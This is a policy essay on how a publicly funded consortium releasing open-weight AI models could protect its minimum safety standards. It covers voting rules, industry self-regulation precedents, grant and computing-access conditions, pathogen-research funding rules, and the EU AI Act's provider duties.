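A safety floor is the set of minimum requirements that members accept on joining and cannot vote to lower. For example, the founding contract might set this floor at 8 weeks of testing.

| Voting rule | If members do not agree | Result without a floor | Result with an 8-week floor |
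|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree | The model comes out with only the tests the contract requires | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Majority | A majority always exists for the middle option | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| All must agree | No release | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
| All must agree, and the start-up is indispensable | No release | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |

The floor makes the most difference where the voting rule is weakest. In the last two rows, it would matter only if the members' preferences changed. If a competitor announced a similar model and every member then wanted half as much testing, the middle preference would fall from 6 weeks to 3, and the public laboratory would want only 8. The floor would still require 8 weeks, even if enough political pressure led the laboratory to accept less.

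The founders can set a floor only as high as prospective members will accept. The start-up will tolerate at most 12 weeks, so it would sign a contract that requires 8 but refuse one that requires 14. If a public funder also makes the floor a condition of its grant, the members cannot remove it even if they all want to.

Measuring testing in weeks keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real floor would need a better measure, because a team can spend 8 weeks running the wrong tests. A useful floor would specify which dangers testers must look for and which results would stop a release. The American chemical industry learned something similar when it tried to regulate itself.

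### Responsible Care

Americans lost confidence in chemical companies during the 1980s, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In response, the main trade association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989.

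Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. Its ten principles and six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify how much a company had to achieve. One code required firms to keep reducing their waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could have complied by using less office paper.

Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote.

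Some scholars thought this could work. Companies might improve to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers, because they came to share the programme's values, or because they learned better methods from one another. Others expected firms to join for the reputation and skip the expensive improvements. King and Lenox compared members with non-members to test these predictions. Members did not clean up any faster and, if anything, improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

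A weakness of this comparison is that firms chose whether to join, and those with the most to hide may have had the most to gain from a respectable label. Economists later compared individual plants and found no evidence that the programme had reduced pollution, either on average or among particular groups of plants. In several versions of their analysis, participating plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity by 7–9% relative to other plants. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so the gap was equivalent to more than a year of normal progress.

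Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). The association could therefore have pointed to falling pollution among its members even if the programme had done nothing. An industry spokesman replied to the research that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks. That sensible change addressed one of the main weaknesses the researchers had described.

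King and Lenox also warn that a common standard can act as a smoke screen. When every company displays the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell the careful ones from the rest. An AI consortium could create this problem if it tested only the underlying model but let members advertise their own products as "consortium tested".

### Why nuclear operators did better

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book, the best-known study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Chemical companies were in much the same position after Bhopal, so a shared reputation can't be what made INPO more effective. A shared reputation may even encourage free riding. *The prospects for industry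 self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that a failure often hurts the whole industry, so each firm can leave the hard work to the others.

INPO sends teams to inspect plants, including experienced staff from other operators, and grades what they find. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The chemical association also relied on embarrassment, and held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could press the laggards to improve. But it had only the companies' own reports to go on, and few executives will be embarrassed by their own assessments.

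Nuclear operators also insure one another through a mutual company, which considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The owner of a badly run plant therefore pays higher premiums even before anything goes wrong.

Finally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Chemical companies also had regulators, but Responsible Care produced no independent findings for those regulators to act on.

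The evidence that INPO worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American nuclear plants during the 1980s, but the NRC was also demanding more of operators in those years. Every operator belonged to INPO, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with. There were also far fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and most were local monopolies, so they lost no customers by admitting mistakes to one another. AI companies are closer to chemical companies in this respect.

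Two cases can't show which of INPO's advantages mattered most. Outside inspection is the best candidate, because the other pressures depend on executives, insurers and regulators having a grade they can believe. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified the collective-action problems in Responsible Care and argued that the chemical industry needed a different kind of regulation.

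An AI consortium could copy much of this. Its inspectors, joined by staff on loan from other members, could review each member's security and show the results to every chief executive. It could raise a member's dues after a bad review and lower them once the member had fixed the problem, which would serve the same purpose as an insurance premium. The consortium can't create a regulator, but it can agree in advance to send serious findings to one. This duty should be automatic, because members that have to vote on whether to report another member will usually find a reason to wait.

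### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, lets a majority tighten a rule for every member country, including those that voted against the change. Governments must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Adding a new chemical is harder, since it takes an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it.

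In practice the governments have agreed on these changes by consensus, but a government that knows it could lose a vote has less reason to hold out. Hovi and Sprinz describe a similar case in the European Union, where talks on requiring catalytic converters in small cars stalled while every government had a veto, and an ambitious agreement became possible after the EU moved to majority voting, though other factors also helped.

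In the five-member consortium, a two-thirds majority requires four votes. If the standard were 2 weeks, four members could raise it to 4 weeks over the start-up's objection. A proposal for 10 weeks would fail because the chipmaker and the software company would also vote against it.

A two-thirds rule also makes a strict standard hard to remove. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, which requires two-thirds of the votes either to ban trade in a species or to lift the ban. Just over a third of the votes can therefore keep a ban in place. If the consortium's standard began at 10 weeks, the university and the public laboratory could keep it there by voting together. This kind of rule protects whatever standard the founders start with, so it works well if that standard is strict.

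A consortium can go further and require fewer votes to tighten a standard than to loosen it. Suppose any three of the five members can raise the standard, but lowering it takes all five. After an alarming incident, the software company might join the university and the laboratory in raising it from 8 weeks to 12. If the software company later changed its mind, the university alone could keep the standard at 12. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal regulation, includes a similar one-way rule, under which safety standards would never fall below a level already set.

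One-way rules have two drawbacks. Tests go out of date, and a consortium that can never drop one will waste time on questions that no longer matter. Members may also refuse to try a stricter standard if they know they can never undo it. The software company might accept 12 weeks for the next model but not for every model after that.

Both problems have fairly simple solutions. Independent testers could have the power to replace an old test with one they consider at least as demanding. Members could also adopt temporary measures that expire after, say, a year, when the standard would return to the permanent floor. The floor should not expire. If members had to renew it, the reversion point would be no rule at all, and the start-up would regain its veto.

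### Starting with the strictest members

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that countries can often cooperate more deeply if a small, keen group starts and admits others later. An agreement that includes everyone from the beginning has to suit the reluctant countries, whereas latecomers have to accept an existing agreement more or less as it is.

If the software company, the university and the public laboratory founded the consortium alone, a simple majority would choose 10 weeks instead of 6. By the earlier arithmetic, the start-up and the chipmaker would then join on those terms, because they can tolerate 12 and 14 weeks respectively.

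But if the five members then voted again by simple majority, the standard would fall back to 6. Starting small therefore works only if the founders make the standard hard to loosen before they admit anyone else. It also costs each founder more at first, since three members sharing a bill each pay two-thirds more than five would. Public money could cover the difference until the others join, which may be a better use of it than subsidising a large and quarrelsome membership from the start.

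### Taking the decision away from the members

Another option is for a safety board, rather than a vote of the members, to apply the founding standard to each model, so that no member could bargain over a particular release. The board would be part of the consortium and decide on risk, but would not answer to the project's managers.

Members could still influence the board. If all five had to approve each appointment, the start-up could reject every strict candidate, and Underdal's law would apply to the board's membership instead of to the tests. Members could also leave seats empty, so the contract has to say what happens when the board has too few people to make a decision. The safe rule is that nothing gets released, which will make the members in the greatest hurry the keenest to fill the vacancies. Long fixed terms and a budget that members cannot cut would also help.

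The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank that wants European planners to move away from consensus, has proposed something partly like this. Its *Building CERN for AI* describes a European laboratory for trustworthy AI that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. A Member Representative Board would guard the laboratory's mission. Two independent expert boards, one for Mission Alignment and one for Scaling & Deployment, would check whether the work was consistent with the laboratory's goals and values and give their feedback publicly.

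The expert boards would advise, while the member countries would keep ultimate control. This is reasonable because elected governments, unlike a panel of specialists, can answer to voters. Public criticism from a respected board would also be embarrassing to ignore, and unlike the chemical association's members, the laboratory would not be assessing itself. But advice alone could not stop governments that were determined to publish a model. Since they could not undo publication, a consortium that borrowed CFG's structure should give the deployment board binding power to stop a release.

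The blueprint also asks for oversight that can adapt as AI becomes more capable. Adaptability is useful, but if members can easily adapt a rule, they can also easily weaken it. The experts should be free to change the tests, but changing the board's powers should require near-unanimity among the member countries.

### Who decides in existing open-model projects

A charter can describe voting in detail and still leave out the people who make the decisions. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects ranged from centralised company projects to grassroots communities, and most had fairly formal and professional governance.

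Across the projects, collaboration tended to be selective and centralised early on, and to widen after the model came out. Linåker and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that most open models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, with little outside involvement before release. Exceptions include BigScience, which involved more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries in developing its BLOOM model.

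Most participants in an open project join too late to influence the irreversible decisions, which are made before publication, so a large membership doesn't guarantee caution. But a small central team is easier to supervise than a crowd, and a safety board would know whom to ask for test results. Seventeen interviews are enough to show how varied these projects are, but not which kind of governance leads to safer releases.

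The study also helps explain why some members might want only two weeks of testing. Users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face tend to try a new model intensely and then move on, and 1% of the models account for 99% of downloads. A start-up that waits four months may lose its audience. A consortium can reduce this risk by starting tests during training instead of waiting for the finished model.

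Linåker and colleagues treat openness as varying across a project's parts, including its data, software, evaluations and models. A consortium whose members disagree could therefore publish most of its code by simple majority as soon as the code is ready, and keep stricter voting rules for the weights and anything else that would help someone misuse them. Members who want to release quickly would then have something to show while the tests continued.

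### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies that build the most capable closed models are also trying to agree on common standards. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites reporting by The Information that the companies hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

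The safety standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly founding would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of late September, the companies had not said how they would enforce any of this. The Hong Kong outlet now財經 reports in *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* that the standards would be voluntary, and that the founders were still discussing who could join and whether the authority would run tests itself.

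Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but FINRA has government backing that the AI plan lacks. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without it. Their plan is now closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA or INPO, although certified auditors would be a clear improvement on companies that assess themselves.

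Three companies could agree on stricter rules than a whole industry would, and others could join later, much as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. But a company that dislikes the rules can stay out, and nothing in the plan so far would put it at a disadvantage for doing so. According to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. But Meta joined Google, OpenAI and xAI in signing a separate White House accord, which includes internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes that accord as voluntary too, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

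A publicly funded consortium could still hire the auditors that the Standards Authority certifies and adopt its incident reports, which would save money and make results easier to compare. But it should not adopt the authority's testing standards as its entire safety floor. The three founders mostly sell access to hosted models, and their standards may assume that a company can still correct its mistakes after release. They could also relax a voluntary standard whenever it suited them. If the consortium's contract only required members to "follow the current industry standard", its safety floor would then drop without any of its own members having voted.

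## The public funder's conditions and how they are enforced

Members can't vote away a minimum safety standard that a public funder has made a condition of its grant. But the condition can be enforced only while the funder still controls something the consortium wants and officials are willing to withhold it. Today's public AI programmes have more detailed requirements for openness than for safety. The United States has attached safety conditions to pathogen research funding since 2014. Its officials applied them to very few projects for years, then to dozens at once.

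### What each instrument can do

Most of a funder's instruments weaken as the money goes out.

| Instrument | What it can compel | Who must act | When it loses force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Safety plans, staff vetting and secure machines before work starts | The officials who choose among applicants | When the funder signs the grant |
| Grant terms | Tests, incident reports and approval before release | The funder, and a court if the recipient disputes a breach | When the grant ends, except for terms that outlast it |
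| Payment by milestone | A finished piece of work, such as a full set of tests | The official who approves each payment | After the last payment |
| Public computing | An immediate stop to training | The centre that runs the machine | When training ends or the developer finds other machines |
| Audit | Records, and answers to questions about them | The funder's auditors | Once the weights are public, except as evidence |
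| Suspension | A pause while the funder investigates | The funder | After the last payment |
| Repayment | The return of money already spent or banked | The funder, often through a court | When the recipient has nothing left to pay with |

Eligibility rules are the easiest to enforce, because the funder only has to withhold the award. In *AI Champions*, a British frontier AI competition, Innovate UK asks selected projects that involve animals for extra information on the animals' welfare, and officials review it before making an award. At the same stage, a funder could examine a consortium's plans for testing and securing a model.

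SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, pays the teams in its Next Frontier AI Challenge in stages. Up to ten teams can each receive up to €3 million, up to six of those can then receive €8 million each, and up to three can receive €15.5 million each. A team that got the maximum at every stage would receive €26.5 million, more than half of it in the last stage, which keeps teams attentive to the funder's conditions for a long time. To enforce safety obligations, a funder would also need to hold back part of the last payment until independent testers had finished, since a team that has been paid in full has little reason to wait for them.

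How much a funder needs to hold back depends on what the consortium would gain by breaking the rules. Let *g* be the gain from publishing without approval, *H* the money the funder still owes, *R* the past payments it could recover, *F* the value of future grants, and *q* the chance that it actually punishes a breach. The conditions deter the consortium when

*q* × (*H* + *R* + *F*) > *g*

Suppose early publication is worth €30 million to the consortium. The funder still owes it €20 million, could recover €40 million and might award another €30 million later. The consortium has €90 million to lose, so it will comply if the chance of punishment is above one in three. A start-up that has spent its earlier payments and wants no more grants has only the €20 million to lose, so even certain punishment wouldn't deter it.

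### Computing time

Domyn (2026) calls EUROPA's allocation of computing time one of the largest the EU has ever made for AI. A funder can stop work faster by withdrawing computing time than by withholding cash, because a developer can keep spending money it has already received but can't keep training on a machine it can no longer access.

The terms of use for LUMI (2026), a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, allow its operator to suspend an account without notice if it has good reason to suspect a breach. Users may work only on the purpose for which they received access. A grant could define that purpose as training up to an agreed hold point, where work stops until a named outside authority allows it to continue. The operator can change the terms on two weeks' notice, and anyone who keeps using the machine accepts the new ones. It could therefore impose a stricter security rule on a consortium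 in the middle of training without a vote by the consortium's members.

Some of LUMI's other terms suit ordinary research but would be risky for an unreleased model. After an account closes, the user has 90 days to ask for a copy of any content they own, and LUMI will make a reasonable effort to provide it. A climate scientist may need this rule to recover years of data, but a consortium that lost its account over lax security could also use it to get a copy of its model's weights.

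LUMI also takes back unused computing time from projects that have used too little by the halfway mark. This discourages hoarding, but a consortium could lose computing time because it paused training to investigate an alarming test result. The terms of a grant for a large model should exclude safety pauses from the project's elapsed time and require the weights to stay on the machine after a suspension.

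The threat to withdraw computing weakens towards the end of training, because preparing a model for release takes far less computing than training it. The threat also depends on the developer having no other source of computing. Domyn says it is building a large AI supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. If EuroHPC suspended EUROPA late in training and the weights had already been copied off the public machines, Domyn might be able to finish the model on its own.

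Smaller AI projects can apply for EuroHPC computing through regular calls, which contain few safety conditions. EuroHPC JU (2025) says its call for AI projects supports "ethical" AI, but reviewers score proposals on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on quality of implementation. EuroHPC JU (2024) set the passing score for this call at 3 out of 5 on each criterion and 10 out of 15 overall, which a team could reach without discussing misuse.

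Successful applicants also promised not to use their results for military purposes, but that promise doesn't bind an army that downloads the published weights. Each project had to submit a final report within three months of finishing, and a team that didn't could lose the right to apply again. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list similar general duties for users of its AI Factories, the support centres around its supercomputers. Users must credit EuroHPC in their publications, help to publicise the results and report after the allocation ends, by which time a developer may have published its model.

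EuroHPC asks for more from the organisations that host its machines. A draft hosting agreement from EuroHPC JU (2022) has sections on liability, termination and liquidated damages (sums the parties fix in advance for a breach). Developers of very large models could sign a similar agreement.

### The Grand Challenge and its duty to publish

The eligibility rules for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which EUROPA won, were about competence and control. According to Cineca, the Italian supercomputing centre, applicants had to be established in the EU, under EU control and led by a private company. They also needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in every official EU language. Digital SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* also mentions commitments to European values and broad community access.

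The only safety condition in the published summaries is compliance with the AI Act. Neither Cineca's summary nor the European Commission's call page mentions a risk test before release. EUROPA would have to obey the AI Act even without a grant, so the condition adds no safety duty, but it does give the funder contractual grounds to act if EUROPA breaches it.

The duty to publish is more definite. It covers the weights and the architecture, and the summaries mention no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. EUROPA could argue that the AI Act takes priority if a release would be illegal, or appeal to the EU's general principle that research should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Relying on either argument would be unwise, because the first doesn't cover a dangerous release that is legal, and the second is weakened by rules that specifically name open weights.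 A consortium could cite the rules to defend publishing its model, but might face a dispute with its funder if it withheld it.

An earlier EU competition gave winners more choice about releasing their weights. In 2023 the Commission and EuroHPC launched the Large AI Grand Challenge, which drew 94 proposals. Each winner had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters and then either release it under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish its research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A winner with safety concerns could have published its findings and withheld the weights. The summaries of the newer competition mention no such choice, although its minimum model size is more than thirteen times larger. 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, puts EUROPA's planned size at about 500 billion parameters.

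A short clause in the grant could solve this problem. It could require publication once the safety board approves it, and treat a refusal by the board as full performance of the contract, so that the consortium would lose no money by withholding the model. The board would have to make the decision, because members with a valuable model might otherwise use safety as a pretext for selling access instead of publishing. LUMI's terms already allow this kind of exception, since users must make their research results public unless they have agreed otherwise.

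### The Genesis call

The Genesis Open Models call requires no risk test before release. Outside contributions must pass five gates, and the one for "rights and handling" could catch some dangerous material, such as a dataset that would help someone make a weapon. But the U.S. Department of Energy lets each contributor specify how its material may be handled, so officials would have to notice if a careless contributor proposed lax terms. Contributed open-weight models need transparent provenance, with training data and evaluation procedures developed through the initiative. Those procedures could include safety tests, though the call doesn't specify any.

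Selected contributors will get early access to evaluate the system as it develops. This may be the most useful safety provision in the call, because scientists outside the core team could spot a problem before publication. However, they would have no power to stop a release. The call also includes no rule for what the department would do with a finished model it considered too dangerous to publish. As the programme's sponsor, the department is in a good position to add one.

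### American rules for risky pathogen research

Some research can make a virus more dangerous, and an accident or theft could then spread it beyond anyone's control. US administrations have tried to manage this risk largely through conditions on funding, so their policies are the closest precedent for attaching a safety condition to public AI funding.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories and a dispute over publishing flu research, the White House paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and the NIH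 let ten of the projects continue.

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services, introduced a review framework called P3CO. The framework covered research that officials could reasonably anticipate would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The funding agency's own staff decided whether a proposal met that definition. If it did, they referred it to a departmental committee for advice, and the agency made the final decision.

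By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. The number may have been low because the definition was narrow and the prospect of a review put some scientists off. But the committee also could not review a project that the funder's staff had failed to refer. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in January 2023 that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. An AI grant would have the same weakness if it required extra review for models with "dangerous capabilities" but left a grant officer to decide which models had them.

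Critics disagreed about whether the framework was too lax or too strict. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby complained in 2019 that the government was approving risky projects without publishing its reasons. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argued that the NIH was failing to refer projects and that an independent body should take over. But more than 150 virologists signed a commentary in early 2023 warning that broad restrictions could slow the development of vaccines and treatments.

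The case of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, gave both groups grounds for complaint. NIH staff decided that its research fell outside the framework but required it to report immediately if results crossed a set threshold. EcoHealth then submitted a progress report almost two years late, and said the reporting system had locked it out. The department's inspector general found in 2023 that the NIH had failed to follow up promptly. The inspector general also found that the NIH had improperly terminated the grant in April 2020, during the political argument over the origins of Covid-19.

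The department suspended EcoHealth's federal funding in May 2024, nearly five years after the report was due. In January 2025, it barred EcoHealth from new funding for five years. The inspector general had also identified about $89,000 in improper costs, out of roughly $8 million in awards. Recovering the $89,000 would do little to deter a serious breach.

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that would take effect a year later. Scientists and their institutions would first identify risky work, funding agencies would check their judgement, and the most dangerous category would go to a departmental review. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to replace it and suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

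The order also made enforcement tougher. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Recipients would have to accept that compliance was material to the government's decision to pay them under the False Claims Act, which lets a private whistleblower sue over false claims for government money and keep a share of what the government recovers. An AI funder could include a similar term so that enforcement depends less on its own officials, although the government can ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's case.

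Press reports in the summer of 2025 said that the NIH had told scientists to suspend all or part of dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. The September deadline passed without a new policy. The number of affected projects had risen from three in five years to dozens in a few months, mainly because different officials were using a broader definition. An AI consortium would need a more predictable trigger, such as a score on a named test, and would need independent testers rather than the grant officer to decide whether the model had reached it.

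Funding rules also don't bind anyone who doesn't take the money. The 2025 order called for a separate strategy to cover research without federal funding. In an AI consortium, a member might use private money to retrain an unreleased model for its own product, so the grant's conditions should apply to any work that starts from the shared weights.

### CEPI's contracts

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and charities launched in 2017 to fund vaccines, has tried to keep some influence after its money has been spent. Developers that accept its funding agree to terms on making vaccines available and affordable to people at risk. CEPI pays in stages and can end its support after a review. Its contracts can also include a "public health licence", which lets CEPI bring in another manufacturer if the original developer can't or won't supply the vaccine.

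A funder that needs willing partners can't set whatever conditions it likes. CEPI replaced its first access policy with a more flexible one in 2018 after drug companies objected, and Médecins Sans Frontières criticised the new version as a retreat from firm commitments. CEPI's influence also depends on how much of a project's funding it provides. It put only about $1 million into Moderna's early work on a Covid-19 vaccine, while the US government committed billions, and most of Moderna's early doses went to rich countries.

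CEPI's licence is meant for cases where a developer supplies too little, but an open-weight consortium could do harm by releasing weights it should have withheld. A comparable clause for AI would let the funder take custody of unreleased weights if the consortium collapsed or seriously breached its safety terms. Like CEPI's licence, this right could continue after the final payment, but it would be useless once the weights were published.

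### A funder that wants the model to succeed

Governments have a stake in the success of the national AI models they fund. When the European Commission announced that EUROPA had won, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the project would show that "we can match the best while staying true to our values". If testers later advised against a release, the Commission would have to disappoint the companies and public bodies it had promised an open model. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it might have to investigate a project it had chosen and praised.

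A single winner makes this conflict worse. If EUROPA broke a safety condition, the Commission would have no second team with a partly trained model. SPRIND plans to have up to three teams in its last stage, so it could drop one and still announce a success.

In the earlier example, a conflict of interest lowers *q*, the chance of punishment. If the consortium thinks that chance is one in five, its expected loss is €18 million, less than the €30 million it would gain. Doubling every penalty would raise the expected loss to €36 million only if officials were just as willing to impose the larger penalty, and they may well not be.

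Divided responsibility could lower *q* further. The Commission chose EUROPA, the EU-funded AI-BOOST project ran the competition, EuroHPC JU (2026) provides the computing, and separate centres run the machines. Each could reasonably expect another to act. The grant should name one official or body that must suspend access after a serious finding, and set a deadline for the suspension.

The funder is more likely to waive a safety condition it should enforce than to block a harmless release, because a new national model has a launch date and the backing of ministers and companies. But political pressure can also work against release. A government that expects blame for an accident may stop harmless work, as many scientists believed the NIH did in 2025.

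### Separate enforcers and public waivers

The most direct answer to the conflict is to give enforcement to a separate agency. In the United States, Senator Rand Paul's proposed Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board with the power to block federal funding for dangerous life-science research. Europe already has public bodies that could do some of the technical work for AI. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. ENISA would be the better enforcer because the Joint Research Centre is part of the Commission. ENISA would still need help with biological and other risks outside cybersecurity.

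Testing a model doesn't give an agency the power to stop it, so the grant's terms would have to suspend payments and access to computing automatically after a serious finding. The terms could also make the last payment depend on a certificate from the testers. An official who wanted to ignore a problem would then have to take a visible step to release the money, instead of merely failing to withhold it.

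CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends that AI safety and security institutes lead the work on risk thresholds, and that models with stronger evidence of safety be released more openly. It also suggests giving applicants with open-source plans preferential access to public computing. These recommendations could conflict, because a team might promise open weights to get the computing before anyone knows whether the model is safe to publish. The preference should go to teams that promise to publish the weights if safety tests allow it.

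Waivers will sometimes be sensible, for example when a test is broken or a model is so far behind existing ones that a full review would waste months. The funder could publish each waiver, the reasons for it and the name of the official who granted it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If the waived test was required before release, the funder should publish the waiver perhaps 30 days before the release, so that outside experts can object while the weights are still private.

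Governments can keep some influence after the last grant payment by acting as customers. CFG puts EU public procurement at about €2 trillion a year and suggests preferring products with demonstrated safety evaluations. A company that hopes to sell services built on the consortium's model to hospitals and ministries would then have a reason to keep testing the model and fixing its flaws. This preference would not influence a member uninterested in public contracts, or an outsider who already has the weights.

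## Legal duties of the consortium and its members

The law can apply to anyone who publishes a model, not only to those who take a funder's money. But a regulator needs someone to hold responsible, and it is not obvious who that is when a chipmaker, a university and several start-ups have built a model together. The EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on general-purpose models, usually places all the legal duties on one of them.

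### Who counts as the provider

The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Giving the model away doesn't avoid these duties, because the definition includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, but a consortium that invites companies to build products on its weights could hardly rely on that exemption.

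The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a short example about consortia. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium that then places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. Officials decide case by case, and the Commission has told companies that contracts between the parties can affect the decision. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

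Domyn leads EUROPA, so it would probably be the provider of EUROPA's model. Fraunhofer would probably have no duties under these rules, however much work it did, and neither would a member that supplied half the chips or most of the data.

The penalties also fall on the provider. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A coordinator with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. One with a turnover below €500 million, such as a new company set up by the members for the project, could be fined at most €15 million. In the earlier funding example, early publication was worth €30 million to the consortium, so a €15 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. In addition to the legal penalty, the founding contract could require any member that voted for an unlawful release to pay an agreed sum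 to the public funder.

The coordinator also needs the other members' cooperation to meet its own legal duties. It can't summarise the training data without their records, or report a theft of weights that a member hasn't disclosed. The contract should require members to hand over this information by a fixed deadline. It should name the provider and give the provider the right to refuse a release, since otherwise the other members could outvote the one organisation that would have to pay any fine.

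### How another member can become a provider

A model can reach the market before its weights are public. The Commission treats a model as on the market once its developer first offers it through an online interface, copies it onto a customer's own machines, or uses it internally in a way that is essential to a service for third parties. If a consortium lets members build commercial products on an unreleased model, the provider's duties may therefore begin months before the planned release. Early access should cover only research, development and testing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for these purposes before they reach the market.

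A member that retrains the model may become the provider of the new version. The Commission expects this only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the potential of the most advanced models to cause large-scale harm). As a rule of thumb, the retraining must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that means about 5 trillion more. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently this large.

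Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount. The rule of thumb is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the removal significantly changed the risk. But most people who alter a published model will have no duties as providers.

### What open release exempts

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have further ones. Open release removes only some of the basic duties.

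| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
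| Tests for systemic risks, and measures to reduce them | No | No | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports and adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. It must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that bans commercial use or charges a fee to companies with many users would not qualify. Providers may still verify users' identities for safety reasons, or restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly.

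The exemption exists because open models help research and their publication already provides much of the information that regulators and customers need. Weights alone don't reveal where the training data came from, so the copyright and data-summary duties remain. Publication also doesn't make a dangerous model safer, so the exemption ends when a model has systemic risk.

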